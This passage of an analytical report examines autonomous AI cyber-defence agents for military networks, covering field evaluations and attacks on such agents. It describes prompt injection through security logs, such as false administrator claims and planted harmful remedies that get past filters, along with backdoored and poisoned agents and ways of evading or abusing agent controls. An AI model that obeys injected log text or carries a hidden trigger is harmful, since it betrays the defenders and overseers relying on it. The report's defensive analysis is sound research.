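| RL, imperfect alerts in training | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
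| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The study's abstract describes the RL agents as more efficient overall than the hand-written rule, but the figures support this only for the agent that trained with imperfect alerts. The other RL agent limited the damage well but shut down too much of the network, so it did worse than the rule against both attacks. The better agent had learned to wait more often, doing so in 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the other. However, the better agent's results varied widely against the exploratory attack, where its total cost had a standard deviation of 4,745 points because in some runs it let the attacker into the office computers.

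False alarms account for most of the difference between machines and people. The people caused less disruption than switching off one office computer for the full two hours. The disruption from the hand-written rule equalled seven or eight such shutdowns, and that from the RL agent trained on perfect alerts equalled ten. Simulated staff activity made the problem worse for the machines. Against the guided attack, it raised total harm by about 80% for the better RL agent and roughly doubled it for the other two. The attacker may also have gained time while an agent responded to false alarms.

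The people's results need some caution because only five took part, and their individual totals ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. Each defended the network once, so the study does not show how well they would do late in a long shift or against several attacks at once. The missing undo command also makes false alarms more damaging than they would be on a real network, where staff would reconnect a healthy machine.

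Against the guided attack, even the people did no better than inaction, though they would have if damage had counted about 10% more. The better RL agent would have beaten inaction only if damage had counted about 3.4 times as much. Against the exploratory attack, the people's penalty was almost three-quarters lower than the penalty for inaction, and the better RL agent's was about a fifth lower.

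Nyberg and colleagues also list mishaps that a simulator would probably not have revealed. Their first version of the blocking command cut a machine off from the monitoring server too, so the agent could no longer see activity on it. Some commands failed because queues were full, but the software treated them as successful. Simulated staff switched machines back on after the agent shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability. A mistake left the attacker's starting machine without monitoring for the whole study, so no defender could see or expel the attacker there.

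A fault disabled much of the attack tool, and the researchers at first attributed its poor results to the defensive agents. They discovered the fault only when they compared the agents with a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to confirm that the attack still worked. Any demonstration of a defensive agent should include such a run, because otherwise the agent may get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway.

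### The NATO exercise of 2022

The best-documented test of a defensive agent in a military exercise took place at NATO's Cyber Coalition in Estonia in November 2022. Six teams, working remotely from several countries, had to set up computer systems and a small power grid for an imaginary military base and keep them running. They did not know the scenario or the networks in advance, and they also attacked one another. According to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, which built the agent, a power cut of more than ten minutes could have taken critical systems offline.

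In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) report that the organisers randomly chose three teams to receive the prototype, an early version of the kind of agent that NATO's research group had proposed. But in the exercise it mainly supported people, by mapping the relationships between machines, traffic and attack patterns and advising its users on what to do next. The researchers measured how long each team's systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments.

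All six teams kept their grids online, so that outcome cannot show whether the agent helped. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence with so few teams. There are 20 ways to choose three teams out of six, so a useless agent would have had a 1-in-20 chance of being assigned to the three best teams. Random assignment was still a strength, because it prevented the organisers from giving the agent to the teams they expected to do well. Blakely and colleagues concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work.

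The experiment is four years old and provides little evidence about current agents. The US Army's AI exercise of April 2026 was only a discussion, so it did not provide the missing evidence. A modern version of the NATO test would need more teams, or the same teams defending similar networks with and without the agent. It would also need attacks hard enough to defeat some of the teams.

### Britain's demonstrations

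The Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) moved agents onto more realistic equipment. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the programme from March 2022 to March 2025, and the engineering company Frazer-Nash led the agents' development. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* reports more than 100 contracted tasks and over £20 million of research.

Developers installed a team of RL agents on a stand-in for the platform management system of a Royal Navy ship. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls this demonstration a world first for a representative military industrial control system. In another demonstration, a "cyber first aid" agent ran on a Dstl drone system, and initial field trials showed that it could work with the drone's systems to carry out responses. Simulators skip this necessary step, but completing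 it does not show how often the agent would stop an attack or needlessly interrupt a flight.

A third project directly tested the move from simulator to range. Developers trained agents in PrimAITE, a simulator of a military communications network, and transferred the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic range. The defence company QinetiQ, which had not trained the agents, evaluated them by how well the network's users could still complete their missions. QinetiQ compared the network with no attack or defender, under attack, and recovering with the agent's help. It also ran the agent without an attack to see whether the agent interfered with normal use.

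This is a better design than a single score because it separates the harm done by the attacker from the harm done by the defender. The last comparison is especially important on a command network, where an agent will spend most of its time with no attack to stop. QinetiQ's account gives no figures, but it says that the evaluators found differences between the two environments that affected the agent, and that more varied training could make future agents more robust. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the transfer had some success but required a lot of engineering.

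### Live networks

Playbooks already run on live networks, but Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. The NGC2 quarantine took place on real Army equipment, but it may have followed a fixed rule.

The British programme planned or ran trials of several tools with military units, but these tools mainly help people understand a network or an attack. One identifies a network's critical devices. Such a tool could give a response agent useful information, but a successful trial of it would not show that software can choose responses well.

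Staff can cautiously test an agent on a live network by letting it recommend actions without carrying them out. Dudman and Bull propose a similar advisory trial on a test network with a real intrusion detector. On a live network, staff could count how many healthy machines the agent would have isolated in a month and estimate how much that would have disrupted the unit. They could not learn what an attacker would have done after each response, so this method measures false alarms much better than protection. The Army's planned pilots of 30 to 90 days could produce such figures if the units record every recommendation and what investigators later found.

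### Why skill fails to carry over

Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, attribute an agent's poor results outside its simulator to two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers translate a network into the inputs, actions, time steps and rewards that an RL agent needs.

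Many simulators tell the agent outright that a machine is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation, because a real defender has only alerts and logs. Simulators also often make the attacker and defender take turns, although on a real network both act at once and a scan may take seconds or minutes. Training usually starts with a clean network and ends after a fixed number of steps, so an agent trained this way gets no practice against an intruder who broke in months before it was switched on.

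Small differences in ordinary traffic can cause failure. Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence*, trained an attack detector on one emulated network and tested it on variations. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.88 on the original network. The score was 0.82 when users and attackers acted at a more realistic pace, but fell to 0.27 when browsers flooded the network with requests for an outside address that the local server could not find. These requests were harmless but made up about 90% of the traffic. A headquarters that loses its internet connection could produce a similar flood. The study did not test a response agent, but one that relied on such a detector would inherit its errors.

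Trained attacking agents have the same weakness. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved an attacking agent from one simulator to another, and its success rate fell by about half, even though they had matched the two simulators' inputs and actions by hand. Further training to make the inputs look alike was essential when the new simulator was very different, but did not help when it was similar.

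The Swedish results suggest that training an agent with imperfect alerts helps a great deal, even though the error rate in training was only 1%. On the range, with staff at work but no attacker present, each type of attack sign appeared falsely in about 3.3% of time steps. Nyberg and colleagues also propose continuing an agent's training with data from the real network. Hicks and colleagues recommend varied attackers, user activity based on real logs, and regular checks that the simulator and a more realistic network respond to the same action in the same way.

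Other researchers have tried to build agents that can defend a network of any size. Dudman and Bull trained a single agent on all five parts of the CAGE 4 network, then used copies of it to defend every part. Four of the parts have up to 16 machines and one has up to 48. The copies lost 2,048 points per episode, while standard agents built separately for each part lost 2,825. They also acted only 6–7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agents. Their defence was still weak, since KEEP lost under 200 points in the same challenge. Differences in testing make such comparisons rough, but they probably do not explain a tenfold gap.

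That experiment shows that an agent can handle parts of different sizes within one simulator, where the attacker and the kinds of alert stay the same. Nyberg and colleagues went further by moving their agents from a simulator to a range without retraining. They also randomly removed machines from a selected set of three, which made no significant difference to the results. But the other 34 machines were always present, and the guided attack did not target the three. A headquarters that splits in two or takes in an allied unit's computers would be a much harder test.

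Language models offer another approach because they already contain general knowledge of computers and attacks. Frazer-Nash reports that in the British programme, an agent built on GPT-4 won 90% of its episodes defending one simulated network and 100% defending another, without special training. It performed as well when the developers altered the networks slightly, but only where its existing knowledge was relevant. Win rates do not measure how much the agent disrupted users.

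### Judging a claimed result

None of these tests involved a real AI-based command system. The Swedish network handled maintenance and payroll, the NATO teams protected a simulated base, and the British agents defended control systems, drones and test networks. The defenders acted on machines, accounts and network traffic, so no published score shows whether an agent would notice that a targeting model had gone wrong, withdraw it at the right moment or avoid isolating the data layer during a fire mission. A convincing test would include a targeting model, feed it false data in some runs, and measure the effect on the commander's decisions as well as on the machines.

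Until such tests exist, a buyer or commander can put the following questions to anyone who claims that a defensive agent works.

| Subject | Question | A convincing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whom did the agent face? | Several kinds of attacker, including some absent from training, with separate results for each and proof that every attack works on an undefended network |
| False alarms | How often did it act against healthy machines? | A count from runs with and without an attack, at an alert rate like that of the buyer's own network |
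| Benign users | What were ordinary users doing? | Late work, remote administration, new software and sudden moves, with results for quiet and busy periods |
| Network size | How did the test network differ from the training network? | A different size and layout, with machines joining and leaving during the test |
| Repeated runs | How much did the results vary? | Several separately trained copies, many runs of each, and the worst runs as well as the average |
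| Mission cost | What did the defence itself disrupt, and who set the price? | Separate figures for damage and disruption, prices set by operations staff, and comparisons with doing nothing, a playbook and human defenders |

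## Attacks aimed at the defensive agent itself

A defensive agent collects records from across the network and has the rights to isolate machines, revoke accounts and restore systems. An intruder who takes over the agent gains all these rights at once, rather than machine by machine, and also gets a map of the network and its decoys. Fooling the agent into using its rights to the intruder's advantage can be almost as useful, because the log then shows only an ordinary defensive action.

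An enemy can hide from the defensive agent, plant false evidence so that the agent isolates healthy command machines, or corrupt its training or updates. If the agent is a language model, an enemy can also feed it instructions through the logs it reads.

### Hiding from the agent

A trained agent reacts to some things and overlooks others, and an attacker who can practise against it will learn which. In *Trident* (August 2026), Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues tested how much such practice helps. They took four leading defenders from CAGE 4 and one from CyberWheel, a second simulator, which they set up as a company network of 15 machines. They stopped the defenders from learning any further and trained a separate attacker against each.

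The Trident attacker combines three language models. One summarises the logs of earlier attacks, a second, the planner, proposes a strategy, and a third turns the strategy into program code. Only the planner learns, and with 7 billion parameters it is small by current standards. The code replaces the rules by which the simulators' standard attackers pick their targets or their next step, but it gives the attacker no new moves. In CyberWheel, the attacker learned to abandon a machine after repeated failures, which kept it away from decoys. In CAGE 4, it learned to keep attacking machines where it already had a foothold instead of exploring.

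| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against Trident | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN, the same design as KEEP | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| HMARL3 | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| HMARL4 | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |
| CyberWheel defender | 4,575 | 36 | 99% |

The four CAGE 4 drops average 628%, but this figure depends heavily on how small the losses were to begin with. HMARL3's percentage drop is far larger than HMARL4's, even though it lost only 717 more points than before, compared with 1,301 more for HMARL4. The four defenders' combined losses rose by 376%.

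These percentages are based on scores, not on counts of machines or networks lost. CAGE 4 scores include the penalty for ordering restorations, so some of the extra loss may come from the defenders' own reactions. Even the worst score in the table is about a third of what an undefended network loses to the standard attacker, so the defenders were probably still helping. In CyberWheel, the defender earns points when the attacker falls for a decoy, so an attacker that avoids decoys would greatly reduce the defender's score even if it did little harm to real servers.

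Learning may not fully explain Trident's success either. H-MARL Expert, apparently the same defender as HMARL3, lost almost exactly as many points to Wrecker, the hand-written script in Rice and colleagues' audit, as to Trident. KEEP's design, however, lost nearly twice as many points to Trident as to Wrecker. Masukawa and colleagues also trained a conventional RL attacker against each defender. It worsened the CAGE 4 scores by only 36% on average, although it did slightly better than Trident in CyberWheel.

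The study is good evidence that agents tuned to one scripted attacker are fragile, but weaker evidence about what an enemy could do to a fielded agent, because Trident's attackers trained against the same defenders they later faced. To do the same, an enemy would need a copy of the agent or something close to it, so a unit should guard the trained agent's files as carefully as its passwords.

An intruder who successfully hides from the agent leaves few signs in the agent's own records, so supervisors have to look for other evidence, such as intrusions that people or other tools found but the agent missed. Decoys that stay untouched while an intruder is active around them are another warning sign.

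### Planting false evidence

An attacker who already controls some machines can interfere with the records those machines send. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes an adversary who drops, delays, replays or invents records to delay detection or provoke a mistaken response. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a mild form of this on an agent that reconstructs attacks from logs. Forged entries amounting to 5% of a machine's daily traffic records cut the share of the agent's findings that were correct from 90.4% to 81.7%, nearly doubling the share that were wrong. An agent with the right to isolate machines may act on a wrong finding that a human analyst could have discarded.

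Suppose a headquarters runs its command system on ten machines, and the agent isolates any machine when the estimated probability that an intruder has taken it exceeds 90%. In the earlier planning example, two alerts raised that probability from 10% to 94%. An attacker who can forge alerts therefore needs only 20, two per machine, to have all ten isolated without putting malware on any of them.

The agent's arithmetic is correct, but one of its assumptions has failed. The 94% figure assumes that a clean machine raises an alert in only 5% of minutes. If forgery raises that rate to 30%, the same two alerts justify a belief of only 31%. The agent cannot account for this unless somebody tells it that the alerts may be false.

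A technician needs 30 minutes to check and reconnect each machine, one after another. The last machine returns after five hours, and by then the headquarters has lost 27.5 machine-hours. Two simple limits reduce this:

- a cap of two automatic isolations an hour
- a list of three protected machines, such as the map server, the data server and the link to the guns, which only a person may isolate

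The table assumes that the attacker forges evidence once for each machine and that nobody notices the pattern.

| Limits on the agent | Most healthy machines offline at once | Machine-hours lost | Can the agent isolate the three vital machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Protected list | 7 | 14 | No |
| Cap | 2 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 5 | No |

With a cap, the loss is only 1.5 machine-hours if supervisors suspend automatic isolation after finding the first two machines healthy. If they do nothing, an attacker can keep one or two machines offline indefinitely by continuing to forge alerts.

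When the attack is real, the cap gives the intruder more time. If an intruder holds all ten machines, an agent without limits can isolate them within minutes. With the cap, the agent isolates the last pair at the start of the fifth hour, and the intruder gets a total of 20 machine-hours on the machines waiting to be isolated. If a person takes over when the agent reaches its cap, and triage and approval take 35 minutes as in the earlier time budget, the intruder gets only about 4.7 machine-hours on the other eight. But 35 minutes is longer than the average criminal needs to reach another machine.

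An attacker can also use up the allowance by forging evidence against two unimportant machines just before the real attack. Reaching the limit of the allowance should therefore alert a person immediately, and the agent should still be able to take milder steps, such as blocking a single route. Protected machines need closer monitoring than the rest, because an intruder who learns which machines are protected will want to hide on them.

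The clearest sign of forgery is a burst of isolations all based on the same kind of evidence from the same source. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the records sent with those received, and checking whether one source accounts for most of the bad reports. Requiring different kinds of records to agree before the agent acts also helps, but *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) cautions that it helps less if the sensors are related.

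### Instructions in the logs

Attackers can put their own text into security logs. If someone tries to sign in with a made-up username or requests a nonexistent web page, the system records the text they typed. This exposes any language model that reads the log to prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to synthetic logs of attacks and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never made it label an attack harmless, but text falsely attributed to a security administrator did so for 68% of attacks. When the model summarised logs with added text that imitated their structure, 96% of its summaries left out the attack or played it down, usually without explicitly calling anything harmless. Software that searches for a false "harmless" label would miss nearly all of these summaries.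 A better check is to compare each summary with the list of alerts and flag any serious alert it leaves out.

An agent that can carry out repairs is a more valuable target. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose and fix faults in computer systems. An outsider with no account sent faulty requests that left a false diagnosis in the logs, along with a plausible but harmful remedy, such as installing an older program with a known flaw. The text contained no orders, only an easy solution to the problem the agent was already working on, and it got past commercial filters that look for injected instructions. In one case, the agent added correct details about the server to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to a person asked to approve the repair. A log entry that recommends a remedy is a telltale sign of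 this attack, because genuine error messages seldom recommend one.

The intruder must get text into the logs for these attacks to work. This is easy on a public website and harder on a closed military network, but captured radios, allied connections, sign-in pages and decoys all offer openings. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a decoy which accepts files lets the intruder write text that a defender is certain to read.

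The main defence is to separate evidence from instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tried this by labelling every log field as untrusted data, which reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Filtering out suspicious phrases reduced it to 13.2%, and labelling the fields while restricting the model to a fixed set of answers reduced it to 11.8%. These averages include kinds of attack that rarely worked, so they understate the remaining danger. With fixed answers, false claims of authority still hid a third of the attacks from the classifier.

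Pasquini and colleagues instead remove text that outsiders could have written before the agent reads the log. This blocked their attacks without making the agent worse at repairs, because diagnosing a fault rarely depends on what a user typed. Removing such text is riskier for a security agent, because the malicious address or command may be the evidence it needs. The agent could have ordinary detection software examine the text and read only the result, but it would then miss anything the software does not recognise.

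### Corrupting training and updates

An enemy who can alter the agent before it reaches the unit can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the agent's behaviour when a certain pattern appears. *SleeperNets* (2024) showed that an attacker who tampers with an RL agent's training can do this while the agent still learns its proper task almost perfectly. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) added backdoors to finished agents by changing their parameters directly. It tested this on six Atari games, which shows that the method works on RL agents but not how well it would work on a network defender. In a headquarters, a backdoored agent might handle every exercise well but ignore one particular intruder.

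As with a poisoned targeting model, ordinary tests are likely to miss this, and a fingerprint reveals only changes made after the developers recorded it. Before installing an update, staff can run the old and new versions through the same recorded attacks and ask for an explanation wherever their actions differ.

An enemy can also attack an agent that continues to learn in service by feeding it false data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* describes a coding agent that uses reports of success and failure to learn which software components work. An attacker sends false reports of failure for the secure components and of success for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Nyberg and colleagues propose continuing to train defenders on data from the real network, which carries a similar risk because an intruder on that network would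 produce some of the data. It is safer to collect the data, inspect it and retrain the agent elsewhere.

### Training against attackers that adapt

Developers can respond to Trident's results by training the defender against attackers that learn. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) applied this approach in CAGE 2. Its attacker had two new abilities. It could flood a machine's services with traffic, and it could break in by a quieter method that monitoring detected 10% of the time instead of 95%. An attacker trained to use these abilities against KEEP disrupted the operational server in 63% of time steps, and KEEP lost 894 points per episode. After retraining against this attacker and two older scripted ones, KEEP lost 40 points and the new attacker no longer disrupted the server.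 KEEP's losses to the two scripted attackers rose only slightly, from 15 to 21 points and from 17 to 19.

That is a large improvement, but Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender only against attackers it had faced in training. A new attacker, trained against the new defender, might find another gap. Developers can keep alternating, training each side against the other's best strategies so far. If each side found the best possible reply in every round, the process would end with neither able to gain by changing its strategy. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that on a large network nobody can compute the best reply exactly, so each side uses the best one that training finds. A defender may therefore seem safe only because training never found the attack that beats it.

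Language models benefit from the same approach. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model to invent prompt injections and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. In scenarios the attacking model had not seen in training, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. The researchers still consider robustness "far from solved". On the hardest of the attack and task types kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attempts.

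Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who writes 50 different entries into a log has an 87% chance that at least one will work. Real attackers may succeed less often, because OpenAI's attacker could rehearse against the model, which had no outside safeguards.

### Fewer rights and different models

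Since no training makes an agent impossible to fool, designers also have to limit what a fooled agent can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the rights its job requires. The language model in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) can only pick from a fixed list of responses. Separate software turns the choice into a command and checks each detail before sending it. Planted text may still cause the model to isolate the wrong machine, so the agent also needs caps on its actions and a list of protected machines, both enforced by software it cannot change.

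*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri et al., 2026) applies the principle to Brazil's armed forces. Its agents would have different access at each level of command and accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command. An agent could suggest isolating part of a network but not do it. This prevents the self-inflicted shutdown in the example, but it also means waiting for a person in every real attack. Braga and colleagues have not yet tested the design in a prototype.

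Tests of such safeguards can also be very small. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) tested its safeguards for a language-model analyst on 20 poisoned alerts. Even if a safeguard stopped all 20, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

A defensive agent built on the same model as the command system may share its weaknesses. One planted message could then cause the command system to leave a threat out of the staff's briefing and cause the defensive agent to dismiss the alert about it. If two unrelated models each fail on 4% of such messages, and their failures are independent, both would fail on the same message only 0.16% of the time. With two copies of one model, the figure could be close to 4%.

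Real models seem to share some weaknesses but not others. Wallace and colleagues tried attacks designed for one model on eight others. Many failed, but one style, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked reliably on a wide range of models. Buying models from two suppliers therefore gives only partial protection, and developers should test the same attacks on both before relying on the difference. A second model also needs its own updates and security checks. As with second checks on alerts, the defender needs its own sources of evidence as well as a different model.

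## Deciding what the agent may do without asking a person

An agent may be technically able to isolate every machine in a headquarters but authorised to isolate only office computers without asking a person. A cap on isolations and a list of protected machines are crude ways to limit that authority. The US Army is looking for more precise ways in two projects. Project Griffin buys defensive agents from industry, and Task Force Lexington builds and trains them in-house.

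### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is a pilot to automate the response to attacks on the Army's part of the Department of War's network. The Army published its call for proposals in August 2026. According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army wants a system that reads alerts in near real time, separates real threats from false alarms, and isolates machines or blocks traffic once the evidence passes set thresholds.

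The agents would send their commands to security tools the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender. For now the commands cover seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*. The US National Security Agency's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* describes a similar split between a central point that makes decisions and separate points that enforce them. The split helps with control because an enforcing tool can reject a command and keep its own record of the commands it received.

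Administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit the "confidence thresholds" that determine which level of response the agent may use. They might let it block one route at 60% confidence and isolate a machine at 90%. These thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is accurate, so that about nine in ten of the machines it rates at 90% are under attack. The isolation threshold should differ between machines, because a single setting for the whole network would make the agent too slow to isolate an office computer and too quick to isolate the map server.

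The Army also wants a service ticket for every action, an "undo" function that reverses commands, and a "master kill switch" that stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds. Because the switch stops only pending actions, it comes too late for an isolation that takes a second. A two-minute countdown before each higher-tier action would make the switch more useful by giving a duty officer a chance to veto a bad decision, and it would still be far shorter than the 35 minutes that triage and approval took in the earlier time budget.

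These controls could also help an intruder. Someone with a stolen administrator account could raise every threshold to 100%, so that the agent almost never acted, or press the kill switch just before an attack. Changes to the settings should therefore need a second person's approval and trigger an alert.

Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, has a similar worry about the agents themselves. He warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed", and asked industry to help introduce them without enlarging the Army's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker might get in. This risk is a reason to give each agent few rights even if it never makes a mistake by itself.

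The Army received more than 100 submissions. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for work worth a combined $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). This sum is about one seven-hundredth of the maximum value of the NGC2 contract, enough for a trial but not for defending the whole network. Amazon Web Services had also taken part in the April tabletop exercise that led to the project.

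The call for proposals describes an "autonomous" system, but in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, expects the agents to respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously". Pugh also acknowledges open questions of policy and law. The Army has therefore asked for adjustable controls while it is still debating where to set them.

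### Task Force Lexington

Army Cyber Command, which will run Griffin's agents, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about ten people. The task force trains each agent for one job that a human would otherwise do, such as analysing a suspect machine. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that every agent has a job qualification record, like a soldier's, and that a human watches it during its missions.

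New agents start in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes cannot reach the live network. People check their work, retrain them and gradually let them operate on the Army's real network, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Eubank, who heads ARCYBER, says the aim is to find out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". By August the command had 17 teams of agents, which it calls "agentic mission elements", searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to Eubank in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

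A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quotes Eubank as saying in October that all work was still "human-in-the-loop". But in August Eubank had told AFCEA's audience that humans were "in and on the loop", and Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with a human team daily, which does not amount to a human approving each action. If the agents take any actions on their own between check-ins, their supervisors are on the loop for those actions, and the command should say which ones they are.

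Starting with few rights is sensible, since an agent that cannot isolate a server cannot do so by mistake. Retraining complicates the plan to widen those rights gradually. An agent that has learned from an error differs somewhat from the one that earned the earlier record, and it may have become worse at something else. When Rice and colleagues retrained the defender KEEP, changing only the random seed, the resulting copies varied widely. The board should therefore have an agent repeat its tests after each retraining, before it uses its wider rights again.

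### When waiting costs more than a mistake

The isolation rule shows when isolating a machine is better than leaving it alone, but not whether the agent should ask a person first. Asking can spare the unit a needless isolation, but any attack continues while the person investigates.

As before, p is the probability that the machine is under attack, L the loss if the attack runs on, r the share of that loss that immediate isolation would save, and C the cost of isolation. Let d be the share of the saving that the unit loses by waiting for a person. To keep the sum simple, assume that this person then always judges correctly, and isolates the machine only if the attack is real. The expected losses are:

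- leave the machine running: pL
- isolate without asking: C + p(1 − r)L
- ask first: p[C + (1 − r(1 − d))L]

Asking saves the cost of isolation whenever the alarm is false, which is worth (1 − p)C on average. The delay costs prdL. Acting alone is therefore better than asking when

**d > (1 − p)C ÷ (prL)**

and asking is better than leaving the machine running when

**d < 1 − C ÷ (rL)**

In the planning server example from earlier, let L = 100 and r = 0.8, and assume the agent thinks an attack is as likely as not (p = 0.5). The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

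| Choice | In barracks (C = 10) | During an operation (C = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running | 50 | 50 |
| Isolate without asking | 20 | 70 |
| Ask, losing 5% of the saving (d = 0.05) | 17 | 42 |
| Ask, losing 20% (d = 0.2) | 23 | 48 |
| Ask, losing 50% (d = 0.5) | 35 | 60 |

In barracks, the agent should act without asking once d exceeds 0.125. During an operation, it should ask a person if d is below 0.25 and otherwise leave the server running. Isolating the server without asking is never the best choice during an operation, however slowly the person responds, because at these odds it does more harm than doing nothing.

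Suppose the possible saving shrinks steadily to nothing over the course of the attack, and a person needs 35 minutes to investigate and approve. In barracks, the agent should then act alone against any attack that would finish within 4 hours 40 minutes. During an operation, asking is worthwhile only against attacks that take longer than 2 hours 20 minutes. If an officer on call could answer in 10 minutes, that threshold would fall to 40 minutes. For a vital server, then, the response to faster attacks should be to find someone who can answer sooner, rather than to let the agent isolate the server on its own.

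If better evidence raises p to 0.9, the agent should isolate the server without asking, even during an operation, if waiting would lose more than about 8% of the saving. But an attacker who can forge alerts can produce a 90% estimate, so a commander may still reasonably keep the most important machines on the protected list.

Assuming that the person always judges correctly makes asking look better than it is. If the person sometimes dismisses a real attack or isolates a healthy machine, the agent should act alone somewhat sooner than these figures suggest.

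### Whether war justifies more autonomy

After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. Pugh told reporters that in a conflict with many simultaneous attacks, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Eubank's staff began to work out what Breaking Defense calls a "risk continuum", a policy on when to give agents more freedom. Eubank said the need to decide how much risk to accept from agents was probably one of the biggest lessons of the exercise.

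There is a good case for giving the agent more freedom in wartime when it defends ordinary machines. If an intrusion into an office computer would do twice as much damage as in peacetime (L = 200) and losing the computer would be no more of a nuisance (C = 10), the agent should act alone once d exceeds 0.0625, half the peacetime figure. Wartime also raises d, because staff are busier and attacks may be faster.

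Vital machines are different because war can raise C more than L. When the planning server moved from barracks to an operation, the agent went from isolating it without asking to never isolating it without asking. If L also doubled, to 200, acting alone would become worthwhile again, but only once d exceeded 0.375, compared with 0.125 in barracks. The ratio of C to L is what matters, so higher stakes in war are not by themselves a reason to give the agent more or less authority.

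Alerts may also become less reliable. In the detection example, a tenfold rise in suspicious but harmless activity reduced the share of correct alerts from 65% to 16%. With the barracks values of C and L, this raises the threshold at which the agent should act alone from d = 0.07 to d = 0.66. An agent that still assumed its peacetime accuracy would overestimate how reliable its alerts were when its commander had given it more freedom.

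A single wartime switch that lowered every threshold would therefore be a mistake. The table shows one way to divide authority that fits the calculation, assuming that alerts stay as reliable as before.

| Action | In barracks | During an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | Act, then report | Act, then report, with a lower threshold |
| Isolate the planning server | Act if approval would take too long | Ask, and leave it running meanwhile |
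| Isolate the link to the guns | Ask | Ask an officer who knows the current fire plan |
| Put a warning beside a suspect model's advice | Act, then report | Act, then report |
| Switch off monitoring, or change its own rights or thresholds | Never | Never |

Someone also has to decide when the wartime settings in the second column take effect. The opening attack of a war may arrive before anyone has declared one, so staff should agree well in advance on those settings and who may activate them.

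### Authority that depends on test results

Researchers have mostly asked what an agent must prove before it is given a particular power. Lohn and colleagues, who interviewed 23 specialists, accept that an agent loses its speed advantage if it must wait for approval at every step, but point out that human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without approval either. They suggest a scale of autonomy like the one for self-driving cars, on which an agent's level would depend on how complex the action is and how much harm an error would do. Each level would have its own testing requirements. They leave open whether exceptional circumstances should earn an agent more autonomy, and whether some actions should always need a human.

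In 2023, companies decided how much autonomy their products had, and trade secrecy made it hard for customers to judge those decisions. Griffin's adjustable thresholds would at least let the Army make that decision itself.

In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and two fellow researchers at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point also write that agents are changing cyber operations faster than anyone is developing the means to deploy them responsibly. They call this gap a "control deficit" and attribute it partly to weak governance and a lack of trust between operators and agents.

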